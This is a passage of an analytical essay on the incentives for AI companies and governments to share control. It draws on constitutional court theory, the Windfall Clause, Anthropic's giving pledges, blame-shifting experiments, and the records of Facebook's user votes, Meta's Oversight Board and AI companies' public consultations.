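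Ginsburg argues that even a party that is indifferent to risk can want this insurance if it is more likely than not to be out of power. Even the favourite may want it, provided the loser gains more from the court than the winner loses. Suppose a court would make the governing party lose 1 unit of value in abandoned plans and save the opposition 3, perhaps by keeping its leaders out of prison. A party with a 70% chance of governing would expect to lose 0.7 and gain 0.9, so it would want the court. Similarly, actors in an AI race might want the winner to be bound by a promise to respect the loser's sovereignty, even if their utility is linear, because the winner would probably gain less from breaking the promise than the loser would suffer.

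The theory predicts weaker courts where one party dominates when the constitution is written. A competing theory predicts stronger courts there, because small parties that fear the dominant party will insist on them. Ginsburg compared 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found powerful and independent courts where politics was divided or deadlocked. France under Charles de Gaulle also fits the first theory. He was confident of winning elections under the new constitution, and the council it created could review laws only before they took effect and only when certain officeholders asked.

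Eighteen countries are too few to settle much, but Ginsburg and Versteeg tested several theories on 204 countries between 1781 and 2011 in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014). They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives countries to adopt constitutional review, but no general evidence for the influence of ideas, federalism or international norms. This is good support for the insurance theory, though it concerns only the decision to adopt review and not later compliance with it.

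Dictatorships are an awkward case. Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force provide for constitutional review, including many in non-democracies. Ginsburg had earlier written that autocrats have no need for it. Some autocrats may create a court on paper and ignore it, or appoint judges who will never rule against them. Either way, they give up much less control than the constitution suggests.

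Politicians in post-war Italy changed their minds about a constitutional court as their prospects changed. The Christian Democrats supported one while an assembly was drafting the constitution and the coming election was uncertain. They won that election in 1948, and the court did not start work until 1956. The Communists and Socialists had opposed the court as contrary to popular sovereignty, but they championed it once they were in opposition.

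Italy's governing party could imagine needing the court one day because it might lose a later election, but a country that won a race to superintelligence might never face another serious contest. So the evidence from courts makes it more believable that uncertain rivals would sign an agreement, but gives much less reason to expect the winner to honour it. Ginsburg also points out that the insurance loses its appeal if one person or body appoints all the judges. Likewise, an AI oversight body would offer the losers little protection if the winner could choose its members.

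### A cheap promise about enormous profits

Companies can also agree to share money before anyone knows who will win. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so extreme that only an economically transformative AI breakthrough could produce them. The share would rise in steps, like an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would owe 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond.

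In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion a year. But a company in 2019 had at best a small chance of ever earning so much. Assuming a 1% chance, payments that continue forever and a 10% discount rate, they put the expected cost at about $649 million. Those inputs seem to give closer to $1.1 billion, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $447 million in cash that year, or $414 million in the 2010 dollars the estimate uses.

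The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend legally, because American courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could have known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with stock options. In 2005, when Facebook was valued at only $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant was reasonable because success on that scale was unlikely, though it would have been absurd pay if anyone had foreseen the gain.

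Waiting makes the promise more expensive. If the chance of the windfall rose to 50%, the expected cost by the same method would pass $32 billion, even before allowing for the shorter wait for the windfall. Some companies may have already missed the cheapest time to make the promise. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). That is still far below the clause's first threshold, which is more than $100 billion in annual profit at today's world product. But investors evidently think very large profits are possible. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

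However, the clause doesn't insure the company that signs it. Under the proposed deal between the United States and China, each side would pay if it won and receive something if it lost. A company that signs the clause also pays if it wins, but if it loses it is treated like everyone else. It therefore needs another motive, such as principle or goodwill. *Democratising AI* (2023) says that one purpose of sharing profits is to let AI labs demonstrate their commitment to the common good. A promise with a low expected cost is easy to make for that purpose, but the low cost also makes it weak evidence of commitment.

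Critics would rather have governments tax the profits and let elected politicians spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. They worry more about evasion. A company could use accounting tricks to keep its reported profits below a threshold, or refuse to pay. Careful drafting and monitoring would prevent some of this, but they admit that the clause alone probably can't stop a company from deliberately defying it.

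### What Anthropic promised around its share sale

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company as dating the pledge to its founding, when the shares were worth very little. Sataua valued the pledged shares at about $79 billion in October 2026. At the $83 offer price, they would be worth roughly $112 billion, before any sales by the founders.

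The company then gave 5% of its own shares to the Public Benefit Fund in October. The fund's first 847 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) allows for more if the company grows. Counting the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, Anthropic expects to dedicate about 20% of its shares to the public good.

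| | Windfall Clause | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the giver promises | Up to half of the company's highest slice of profit | 80% of each founder's shares | 5% of the company's shares |
| How it grows | Higher rates as profits rise relative to the world economy | With the share price | With the share price, plus up to 2% more of the company at each 50% rise |
| Whether the giver can back out | No, if the contract is well drafted | Yes | The board can decline to add more shares |
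| Who chooses the recipients | Distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues leave to later design | The founders | Anthropic's board, until it approves another arrangement |

Like the Windfall Clause, the fund gives more as the company does better. Its first milestone would be a share price of $124.50, held for most of a roughly six-month trading period. Reaching it would only give Anthropic's board the option of adding shares, whereas a milestone under the clause would create a debt. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary, so until it passes something on, Anthropic has only moved the shares from one part of the company to another.

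The founders' pledge is more exposed to the problem of the expiring offer. Its expected cost was small when they made it, but keeping it now would cost them more than $100 billion. They may well keep it, but no contract obliges them to, and the prospectus describes it as voluntary and revocable. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

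Even if the founders and the company give everything they have promised, the founders will keep control, because they keep their special share and the fund holds non-voting stock. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, the fund's shares would normally gain votes if the fund transferred them to an independent charity. Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that other shareholders divide, so the founders would still have their majority. A charity that received the whole fund might end up with a few per cent of the vote.

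A company could use the same kind of milestones to share control. While success was still unlikely, its founders might promise that their special share would lose its majority if the company ever became worth $10 trillion, or that an outside body would then gain a veto over its most powerful models. A binding outside decision that begins automatically in this way would be L4 on the Democracy Levels. The founders would be giving up a small chance of a lot of power, which is much easier than giving up power they already have. Anthropic's milestones add only money, and because the company is already worth $1.5 trillion, its founders would give up far more by making a similar promise about votes now than they would have when they started.

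## How sharing a decision can lower reputational risk

A company sometimes prefers not to make a decision itself because of reputational risk, which is the expected loss from public blame, including lost customers, staff, investors and political goodwill. In the acceptance condition, this risk is part of *A*, the loss an actor avoids by sharing control. Unlike with joint limits on a race, a company can hand over a single decision on its own and may be better off even if its rivals don't do the same.

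### Decisions with no safe answer

Social media companies faced this problem before AI companies did. In 2020 President Donald Trump accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of being under left-wing control and threatened action against them. Kamala Harris, then a senator, had already asked Twitter to remove Trump's account for breaking its rules. Whether Twitter removed the account or kept it, the company would anger one of them and millions of their supporters.

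In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya, who later led the Democracy Levels work, argues that sharing a decision can protect a company when a policy divides the public so deeply that no choice looks good. A company that decides alone takes all the blame from the losing side, and politicians on that side may retaliate. It can't simply pass the question to the government, because the US constitution limits what the government can do about speech and elected politicians have their own stake in the answer. Ovadya thinks that even chief executives often don't want the responsibility. If a body that represents the affected public decides instead, the losers have a less obvious target, and the company can tell angry politicians that the public chose the rule. Ovadya calls this a "people's mandate".

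AI companies face many decisions like this. Ovadya and colleagues mention sensitive cultural issues, trade-offs between liberty and safety, and the default behaviour of AI systems. Deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion with someone who hasn't asked for a particular point of view is probably as hard for a company as any decision Twitter faced.

### The platform assembly

Ovadya proposes a platform assembly, a version of the citizens' assemblies that governments have used for difficult policy questions. His example is the question of which political ads Facebook should allow in the United States and how narrowly advertisers should be able to target them.

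Facebook would pay a fixed sum to an independent organisation that runs such assemblies. The organisation would invite users, and perhaps other people affected, to enter a lottery, and would draw about 100 members who together resemble the population. Members would be paid for their time. They would spend one to three weekends learning about the issue from politicians, campaigners, experts and Facebook, then at least one more weekend debating proposals in small groups before voting. Anyone could watch the hearings, but not the small-group discussions. Ovadya estimates that the process could take less than three months.

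Facebook would say beforehand what it would do with the results. It could promise to adopt every proposal that won more than 70% of the vote, to explain in detail why it was rejecting any proposal that won more than 50%, or both. If it made both promises and 74 of 100 members voted to ban narrow targeting, Facebook would have to ban it. If 60 voted for the ban, Facebook could refuse but would have to explain why to the public, and if 45 did, it could refuse without explaining. The 70% promise is binding, which is L3 on the Democracy Levels. Under the 50% promise, the vote is still advice, but more awkward to ignore.

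The high threshold protects Facebook from a narrow majority, but it may also leave the company without an assembly decision to point to when it most needs one. If the public is evenly split and the assembly resembles the public, no proposal may reach 70%. Facebook would then have to decide alone, after the public had seen the assembly disagree.

Ovadya replies that people who learn and deliberate together often find common ground. He points to assemblies on abortion in Ireland and nuclear power in South Korea, which he says won broad support for their conclusions. But both assemblies served governments, which can claim to act for the whole public. A company that pays for an assembly about its own products will probably find it harder to convince people that the result is their own. Ovadya also worked with Twitter on a pilot, but it stalled when the company changed owners in 2022, according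 to his *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023).

### A cure for weak self-control

Gowder (2023) argues in *Platform Democracy Now!* that platform companies would make more money if they gave up some control. In the long run, a platform does best if users and advertisers trust it to enforce its rules evenly. But bending a rule may help in the short run, such as when a popular rule-breaker brings in traffic or a powerful politician threatens to punish the company for enforcing the rule. Executives who can overrule any decision face this temptation every time. Each exception may look sensible by itself, but together they can drive users and advertisers away.

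Gowder's main example is Trump's accounts. Press reports described senior Facebook executives stepping in to protect Trump and other right-wing figures from rules that staff wanted to enforce. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the heads of Facebook and Twitter reversed course and banned Trump. Gowder suspects that they might have avoided the emergency if they had been unable to make exceptions from the start.

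Outside control can also discourage threats. Suppose a politician uses 1 unit of political capital to make a threat and gains 5 if the company gives way. The threat is worth making if the company is more than 20% likely to give way. If an outside body makes the decision and the company can't overrule it, the company can't give way, so a politician who is only bluffing has no reason to threaten it. But a politician who really means to punish the company becomes more dangerous, because the company can no longer avoid punishment by changing the decision.

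Asking a company with weak self-control to restrict itself is somewhat circular. Gowder accepts that companies may be unable or unwilling to create the councils he proposes, and concludes that governments would have to start them, partly because companies would need protection from competition law. His argument therefore gives stronger reason to think that a company would benefit from sharing control than that it will do so.

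He also argues that the councils would be cheap. Facebook reportedly spent $13 billion in five years on content moderation staff, and paying a few thousand council members and assistants would add little to that. This argument addresses *D*, the cost of the process, but not *C*, the value of the control the company loses, which is likely to worry executives much more.

### How much blame sharing has to remove

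Ovadya and colleagues argue that, for several critical kinds of decision, democratic systems cost companies substantially less than complying with regulation after the fact, a forced reorganisation under competition law, or a fall in market value after the public loses trust. They give no figures and cite no study that compares these costs.

The comparison is also incomplete because a company pays for a democratic process every time it runs one, while a forced break-up may never happen and the process might not prevent it. A better comparison would weigh the cost of the process against how much it reduces the expected loss from a break-up.

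Suppose an AI company faces a 10% chance each year of a backlash over its chatbot's answers to political questions, and that the backlash would cost it $2 billion (all figures here are invented). Its expected loss is $200 million a year. An assembly with binding power would cost $20 million to run, and a 5% chance of a ruling that costs the company $1 billion would add an expected $50 million. Sharing the decision therefore has an expected cost of $70 million, so it pays only if it removes more than 35% of the expected loss from the backlash.

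If the chance of a backlash were only 3%, the expected loss would be $60 million, and the assembly would be a bad deal even if it removed all the blame. A company has to be quite worried about its reputation to share a decision for this reason alone.

An advisory assembly is much cheaper than a binding one because the company can reject the $1 billion ruling. If rejecting advice costs nothing, the company pays only the $20 million, and the assembly breaks even if it removes 10% of the expected loss. Binding power is then worth accepting only if it removes at least 25 percentage points more of the expected loss than advice does.

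| Share of the expected loss removed by advice | Share removed by a binding process | Net gain from advice | Net gain from a binding process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | $10 million | $30 million |
| 30% | 50% | $40 million | $30 million |
| 30% | 70% | $40 million | $70 million |

In the middle row, the company chooses consultation even though giving others binding power would protect its reputation better. Token participation is attractive for the same reason, as long as the public gives a company nearly as much credit for asking people's views as for following them.

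The expected loss is much harder to estimate for real AI companies. Investors don't seem to demand shared control, judging by Anthropic's record share sale, though we can't tell from the sale whether they would have paid more if outsiders had had some power. Customers may feel differently. Staff can do a company serious harm, but they don't always want more checks on its leader. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees revolted against the board that had dismissed Altman.

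### Whether blame moves with the decision

Experiments provide good evidence that people can shift blame by letting someone else choose. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth real money. One player, the dictator, could split the points evenly, with 5 for everyone, or unevenly, with 9 each for the dictator and a second player and 1 each for the other two. The dictator could also leave the choice to the second player, who then had to make it.

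The researchers then chose one of the other two players at random. That player could give up one point to take away up to seven from the rest of the group. Bartling and Fischbacher treated these deductions as a measure of how responsible each player seemed. In a separate version, the dictator could delegate the decision to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the uneven split. The table gives the average deductions when the split was uneven.

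| Who chose the uneven split | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to the second player cut the dictator's punishment by 69%. In the version with a die, delegating cut it by only 36%, from the 4.64 points lost by dictators who chose the uneven split themselves.

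Dictators seem to have understood this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when punishment was possible. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an average payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the even split and 4.73 for the uneven one. When groups played ten rounds with changing partners, the pattern of punishment stayed the same even as they gained experience, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

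If a company could shift blame as well as these dictators did, it would remove 69% of the expected loss and save about $139 million, twice the cost of the binding assembly in the example. Removing 36%, as the die did, would barely cover that cost. But students who lose a few francs to a stranger are in a very different position from a public that is angry with a famous company. Partners also changed during the experiment, so nobody could learn that a particular dictator always delegated and always came out ahead, whereas people can learn this about a company.

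Delegating only the announcement of a decision may increase reputational risk. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, ran a similar game in which the decision-maker made the choice but could have a spokesperson communicate it. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson communicated an unfair decision. A company that makes a decision itself and has an advisory panel present it could face the same problem.

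Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to calculate responsibility. When a bad outcome happens, its probability has risen from the level observers expected at the start to 100%. Each player is responsible for the part of the rise that their own action caused.

Suppose the public thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will end up with a policy that harms its users. The company then gives the decision to a panel that the public expects to choose the harmful policy half the time. This raises the probability by 20 percentage points, from 30% to 50%. If the panel chooses the policy, it raises the probability by another 50 points, to 100%, so the company gets 20/70, or 29%, of the blame. If everyone knew that the panel was 90% likely to choose the policy, the company's share would be 60/70, or 86%. A panel that obviously does what the company wants should therefore protect it little from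 blame.

This measure predicted punishment in the experiment better than measures based on dislike of inequality or on the players' intentions. But people don't always reason so carefully. In a later version of the game, delegating ruled out a fair split, and recipients still punished dictators less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split themselves. A powerful actor may therefore be able to shift some blame even to a panel that has no good options.

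### Whose rulings people accept

In the delegation experiment, the second player gained as much as the dictator from the uneven split, but a company that wants a people's mandate needs a body whose decisions the public will accept even when it dislikes them. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. They asked participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision and then rate the decision-maker on trustworthiness, fairness and similar qualities.

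| Who decides | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| The head of the social media company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Three people from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Thirty people from a nationally representative pool who pass a knowledge test and discuss the content | 4.2 |

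The head of the company did no better than chance, so a chief executive has little legitimacy to lose by handing over this kind of decision. Ordinary people did as well as experts when the group was large enough, knew something about the news and could talk among themselves. Increasing the group from 30 to 3,000 people did not improve the results, so an assembly of about 100 should be large enough.

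Republicans rated the best juries of ordinary people above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the opposite. A company that fears retaliation from both parties may therefore be safer with a well-informed jury than with an expert panel. But even the highest ratings were only slightly above the middle of the scale. People who dislike a ruling may object less when a good jury makes it, but they are hardly enthusiastic.

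An earlier and much smaller experiment is less encouraging. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove or keep controversial posts. The decisions were random, but each participant saw one supposedly made by each of four processes: a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. They then rated the legitimacy of each process from 5 to 25.

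Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms, 1.7 higher than juries, and 1 higher than contractors, though the difference from contractors could easily have been chance. Agreement with the decision mattered more than the process. One extra unit of measured agreement raised the score by about 1.9 points, more than the gap between the best and worst processes. Pan and colleagues also found no sign that disagreement did less damage when a panel or jury made the decision.

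The juries' poor result may reflect how little participants knew about them, since the descriptions were deliberately short. Martel and colleagues specified their juries' size, knowledge and methods, and those details closed the gap with experts. But neither experiment measured whether anyone would stop using a product, leave a job or support a new law. A better rating is a reason to expect less backlash, but a company can't use it to determine whether it would clear the 35% threshold.

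### Less blame without better decisions

A company that shares a decision to protect its reputation wants less blame. Better decisions can reduce blame, but the company can also benefit if the decision stays the same. In the earlier example, if the assembly chose the policy the company would have chosen anyway, shifting 69% of the blame would still save the company $139 million, but anyone the policy harmed would be no better off.

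This motive also affects which decisions a company will share. Bartling and Fischbacher begin their paper with Machiavelli's advice that princes should delegate unpopular measures and keep the power to grant favours. An AI company that followed this advice would hand over decisions that cause a lot of anger and bring in little money, such as how a chatbot discusses religion. It would keep decisions about how quickly to train its next model, where *C* is much larger and most people can't see what it is choosing. Even a serious risk doesn't hurt a company's reputation while nobody outside the company has noticed it.

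Sharing a decision is more likely to change it if the assembly is independent of the company. An assembly is more independent if the company can't choose its members, cut its funding halfway through or dictate the organiser's conclusions. Ovadya's lottery, fixed payment and outside organiser help prevent all three. The company would still choose the question, but the Belfer Center paper suggests that a separate body, such as Meta's Oversight Board, could choose the issues instead.

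Companies may get little credit for making a committee independent. Pan and colleagues expected people to value independence, but after reading participants' written explanations, they doubted that it was a major reason for the ratings. Participants wrote more about whether a group or a single person decided, and 42% expressed some support for the idea that groups are more trustworthy or impartial. If that is typical, a company can improve its image by appointing a committee, and it will need some other reason to make the committee independent.

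Whether rulings are binding matters more to the company's own argument. If the company can veto a ruling, it has in effect approved every ruling it lets stand, and it can't honestly tell an angry politician that it can't change the decision. The politician will ask it to use its veto. If rulings are binding, the company can't overturn them unless it abolishes the process.

Gowder sees some value in letting a company defy a council's decision. In his scheme, defiance would damage the company's reputation, so the company would resort to it only when a great deal was at stake. Its willingness to accept that damage would also be evidence that the council might have underestimated the harm to the company.

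A company could set a price in advance for defying the assembly. Suppose the AI company in the example promises to obey its assembly or pay $200 million to a charity it doesn't control. It would pay the $200 million rather than obey the $1 billion ruling, so the expected cost of a bad ruling would fall from $50 million to $10 million, plus the cost of any blame for defying the assembly. Leaving that blame aside, sharing would then need to remove only 15% of the expected loss instead of 35%. The company would still have to obey any ruling that cost it less than $200 million, so it would give up much more control than if it only asked for advice.

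## What happened when companies gave outsiders a say

Several technology companies have already let outsiders advise them or make decisions for them. Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, has the longest record. It let users vote on its rules and later created a board that can overrule it on individual posts. AI companies have mostly asked samples of the public for advice. Most of these trials were motivated largely by reputation, so they test whether a company has to give up power to win trust.

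### Facebook's user votes

In early 2009, Facebook changed its terms of service, and users protested because they worried about who would control the information they had posted. The company backed down after 150,000 of them formed a group, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), a statement by the privacy organisation EPIC. Facebook (2009) then promised users a vote on the replacement rules and, if they approved those rules, on later changes that attracted enough comments. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users voted. Facebook kept all decisions about when and how to launch products.

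Facebook won praise before anyone had voted. Its announcement quoted the director of Privacy International, who said that no other company had made "such a bold move towards transparency and democratization", though he warned that the devil would be in the detail. A founder of the protest group expected the decision to "go far in restoring people's trust". Facebook chose which reactions to print, but both people had a record of criticising companies like it.

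| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | More than 600,000 | About 60 million | About 75% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | More than 900 million | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | More than 1 billion | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88% against the changes | Adopted them |

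Turnout in 2009 was only 0.32%, but Facebook said it would ignore its turnout threshold and accept the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook gave up nothing by doing so, because most voters had chosen the rules it wanted. It went ahead with those rules, as Ortutay reported in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009). When voters opposed the company in June 2012, it applied the threshold and treated the result as advice. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces Facebook's explanation.

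Facebook's last user vote was partly about whether to keep holding such votes. Until then, any proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments had gone to a vote, and the new policy removed this step (Reason, 2012). Users voted heavily against the changes, but Facebook adopted them. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, defended the decision by pointing out that less than 1% of users had taken part. He also said that users' comments and discussions with regulators had led the company to clarify its policies on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates. If so, users had more influence through comments than through the vote.

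Facebook could reasonably argue that the 0.07% of users who chose to vote didn't represent the rest, but it had designed the process itself. The result would have been binding only with almost 450 times as many votes as were cast in December 2012, and after the first vote the company knew roughly what turnout to expect. A random sample of users would have been far more representative and would have needed no turnout rule. On the Democracy Levels, the votes were formally L3, where outsiders make binding decisions, but in practice they were closer to L1, where outsiders only advise.

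Facebook retreated in 2009 when 150,000 people protested, but it went ahead in December 2012 despite 589,141 votes against it. The 2009 protesters could damage its reputation when it had about a fifth as many users. EPIC also asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the 2012 proposal, without success. User numbers are a crude measure of trust, but Facebook had passed a billion users by then, so it had little sign that overriding the June vote had driven people away.

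### The Oversight Board

Facebook's next experiment gave a much smaller group more power. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested a kind of supreme court for the company in April 2018, shortly before his first hearing in Congress. Facebook was under attack over Russian influence operations on its platforms and over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, argues that the company mainly wanted people to accept its decisions as legitimate and unpopular decisions to do it less harm, and that making better decisions was a minor aim.

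The Oversight Board, whose first members Facebook (now Meta) announced in 2020, includes former judges, law professors, journalists and political leaders. The company put $280 million into an independent trust to pay for it. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether a post should stay up, and should also apply them to identical posts in a similar context. The Board can only make recommendations on general policy, but Meta has to respond to them publicly.

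The Board had no say over most of Meta's business. When Douek wrote, it had no general power to review decisions about accounts, advertising, groups, product features or how widely Meta's systems spread a post. She compares the Board to courts in authoritarian states, which rulers can leave fairly independent if the courts are kept away from anything important to the regime. In terms of the acceptance condition, Meta kept the value of the control it lost (*C*) low by letting independent people decide only a narrow range of issues.

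Facebook referred its most controversial case to its Oversight Board, asking whether it had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely in January 2021. Clegg (2021) stressed in *Referring Former President Trump’s Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board* that nobody at the company, including Zuckerberg, could overrule the Board's decision.

In May the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but rejected the indefinite penalty, which was not in Facebook's rules. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty and accused it of trying to avoid its responsibilities. In the company's reply, *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, Clegg (2021) welcomed the support for the suspension and pointed out that the Board had not said how long the suspension should last. Facebook settled on two years the following month.

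This outcome complicates the theory that a company can shift blame by delegating a decision. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the player who received the decision had to make it, whereas a real body can return the hardest part of a decision to the company. Two New York Times headlines that Douek cites suggest that both the Board and Facebook were blamed. On the day of the ruling, one reported that lawmakers had slammed the Board's decision, and the next day another reported that Facebook's "Supreme Court" had told Zuckerberg "he's the Decider". Two headlines can't show how much blame each received, but Facebook clearly didn't escape all of it.

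The Board's own reputation improved greatly. Early critics had called it toothless and a sham, but within a few years leading newspapers were reporting its rulings much like court rulings, and civil liberties groups and UN officials were sending it comments. Douek thinks it earned some of this respect by winning real reforms and exposing how Meta makes decisions. But she argues that much of the rest came from looking like a court while avoiding the hardest questions. For example, when it considered Meta's ban on adult nudity, it told the company to define criteria that respected human rights, although defining such criteria was a core part of the Board's job.

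Douek attributes this caution to the Board's position. The Board needs public approval, which makes it harder for Meta to ignore, but it also needs Meta's cooperation. One member worried that if the Board played "too hardball, they may shut us out entirely".

The Board does get results. Meta had responded to 326 of its recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, and has implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. One recommendation led Meta to tell more users when it had removed their posts because a government said the posts broke local law. But these figures count a small change to a notification the same as a major change in policy, so Meta can easily reach a high percentage by accepting the recommendations that require little change. Douek also points out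 that the Board tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations, not whether users are better off.

### The Board in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta began replacing professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts. It also changed its rules on hateful conduct. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published that April, the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. In the same set of rulings, the Board ordered Meta to take down five posts about migrants and the 2024 riots in Britain. Although the Board could overrule Meta on individual posts, it had no power to stop Meta from rewriting its rules.

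Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board itself then seemed to become more tolerant of harmful and discriminatory speech. The Board may have been following Meta's change of direction, as Douek's account of its incentives would predict. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes only from the first decisions after Meta's announcement.

Meta did consult the Board about introducing Community Notes in other countries. It asked what should lead it to exclude a country, and the Board replied in March 2026 with a list of dangers, such as organised disinformation and high-risk elections. The Board also asked for a report every six months on how Meta was applying its criteria to each country. Meta had promised to respond within 60 days of receiving the advice. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta says it is "implementing in part" and intends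 to update the Board on any criteria it considers, which is much vaguer than what the Board requested.

By September, Meta had announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) objected that it was still waiting for the first report, and that some of those countries certainly had the problems it had warned about. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) describes the tests as a possible step towards replacing professional fact-checkers. Meta had asked the Board where to introduce Community Notes, a much safer question for the company than whether to keep fact-checking. In Meta's defence, the Board had recommended testing before a wider launch and gave Meta credit for doing so.

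In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's money, might stop paying after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. In May, Meta promised funds through 2028. It also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations, according to *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* by Carozza, the Board's co-chair. The new payment was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Quartz reported that Meta's previous commitment, made in 2024, was for at least $30 million a year over three years.

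The Board kept criticising Meta despite a threat to the Board's own budget. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) condemned the company for removing an Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement before the US midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. It added that Meta still hadn't published the measures of how well it protects elections that the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. So the Board has kept its independence fairly well, and Meta has been able to tolerate the criticism.

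### What AI companies have tried

AI companies began involving the public later and have given up less control. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most of them liked the idea of involving the public but could describe few examples. The method they mentioned most often was asking outsiders, generally experts, for feedback on a product.

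Staff gave several reasons. Participation was expensive, because a company has to build relationships with people before it needs anything from them. Few employees had the right training. Nobody was clearly responsible for participation, teams didn't know what other teams had tried, and a person who championed it could end up working against the company's direction. Several staff had to justify their projects by promising more revenue. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

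General-purpose AI made this harder, since people can discuss a particular product more easily than a model with many uses. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies' piecemeal projects gave participants no decision-making power. Their twelve interviews are too few to represent the industry, but most of the interviewees were already interested in participation, so the typical company was probably doing even less.

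In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution, a set of principles for training a chatbot. Anthropic used it to train a research model. The company later added one of the public's principles, about respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3, a model it released to customers. Anthropic chose which principle to add and was free to add none.

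The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objects that the constitution affected only part of the model's training. It also thinks the organisers told participants too little about the task and the limits of language models, and cites entries such as "AI should be more convenient". Vague principles weaken participation because a company can adopt one without changing anything.

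In the same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams to test ways of finding out how the public wants AI to behave. The findings were purely advisory, and the Odyssean Institute calls the programme market research masquerading as a public good. That is a little harsh, because a company that wants to share decisions needs to know which methods work. But the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models, where giving the public a binding say would have been a much bigger sacrifice.

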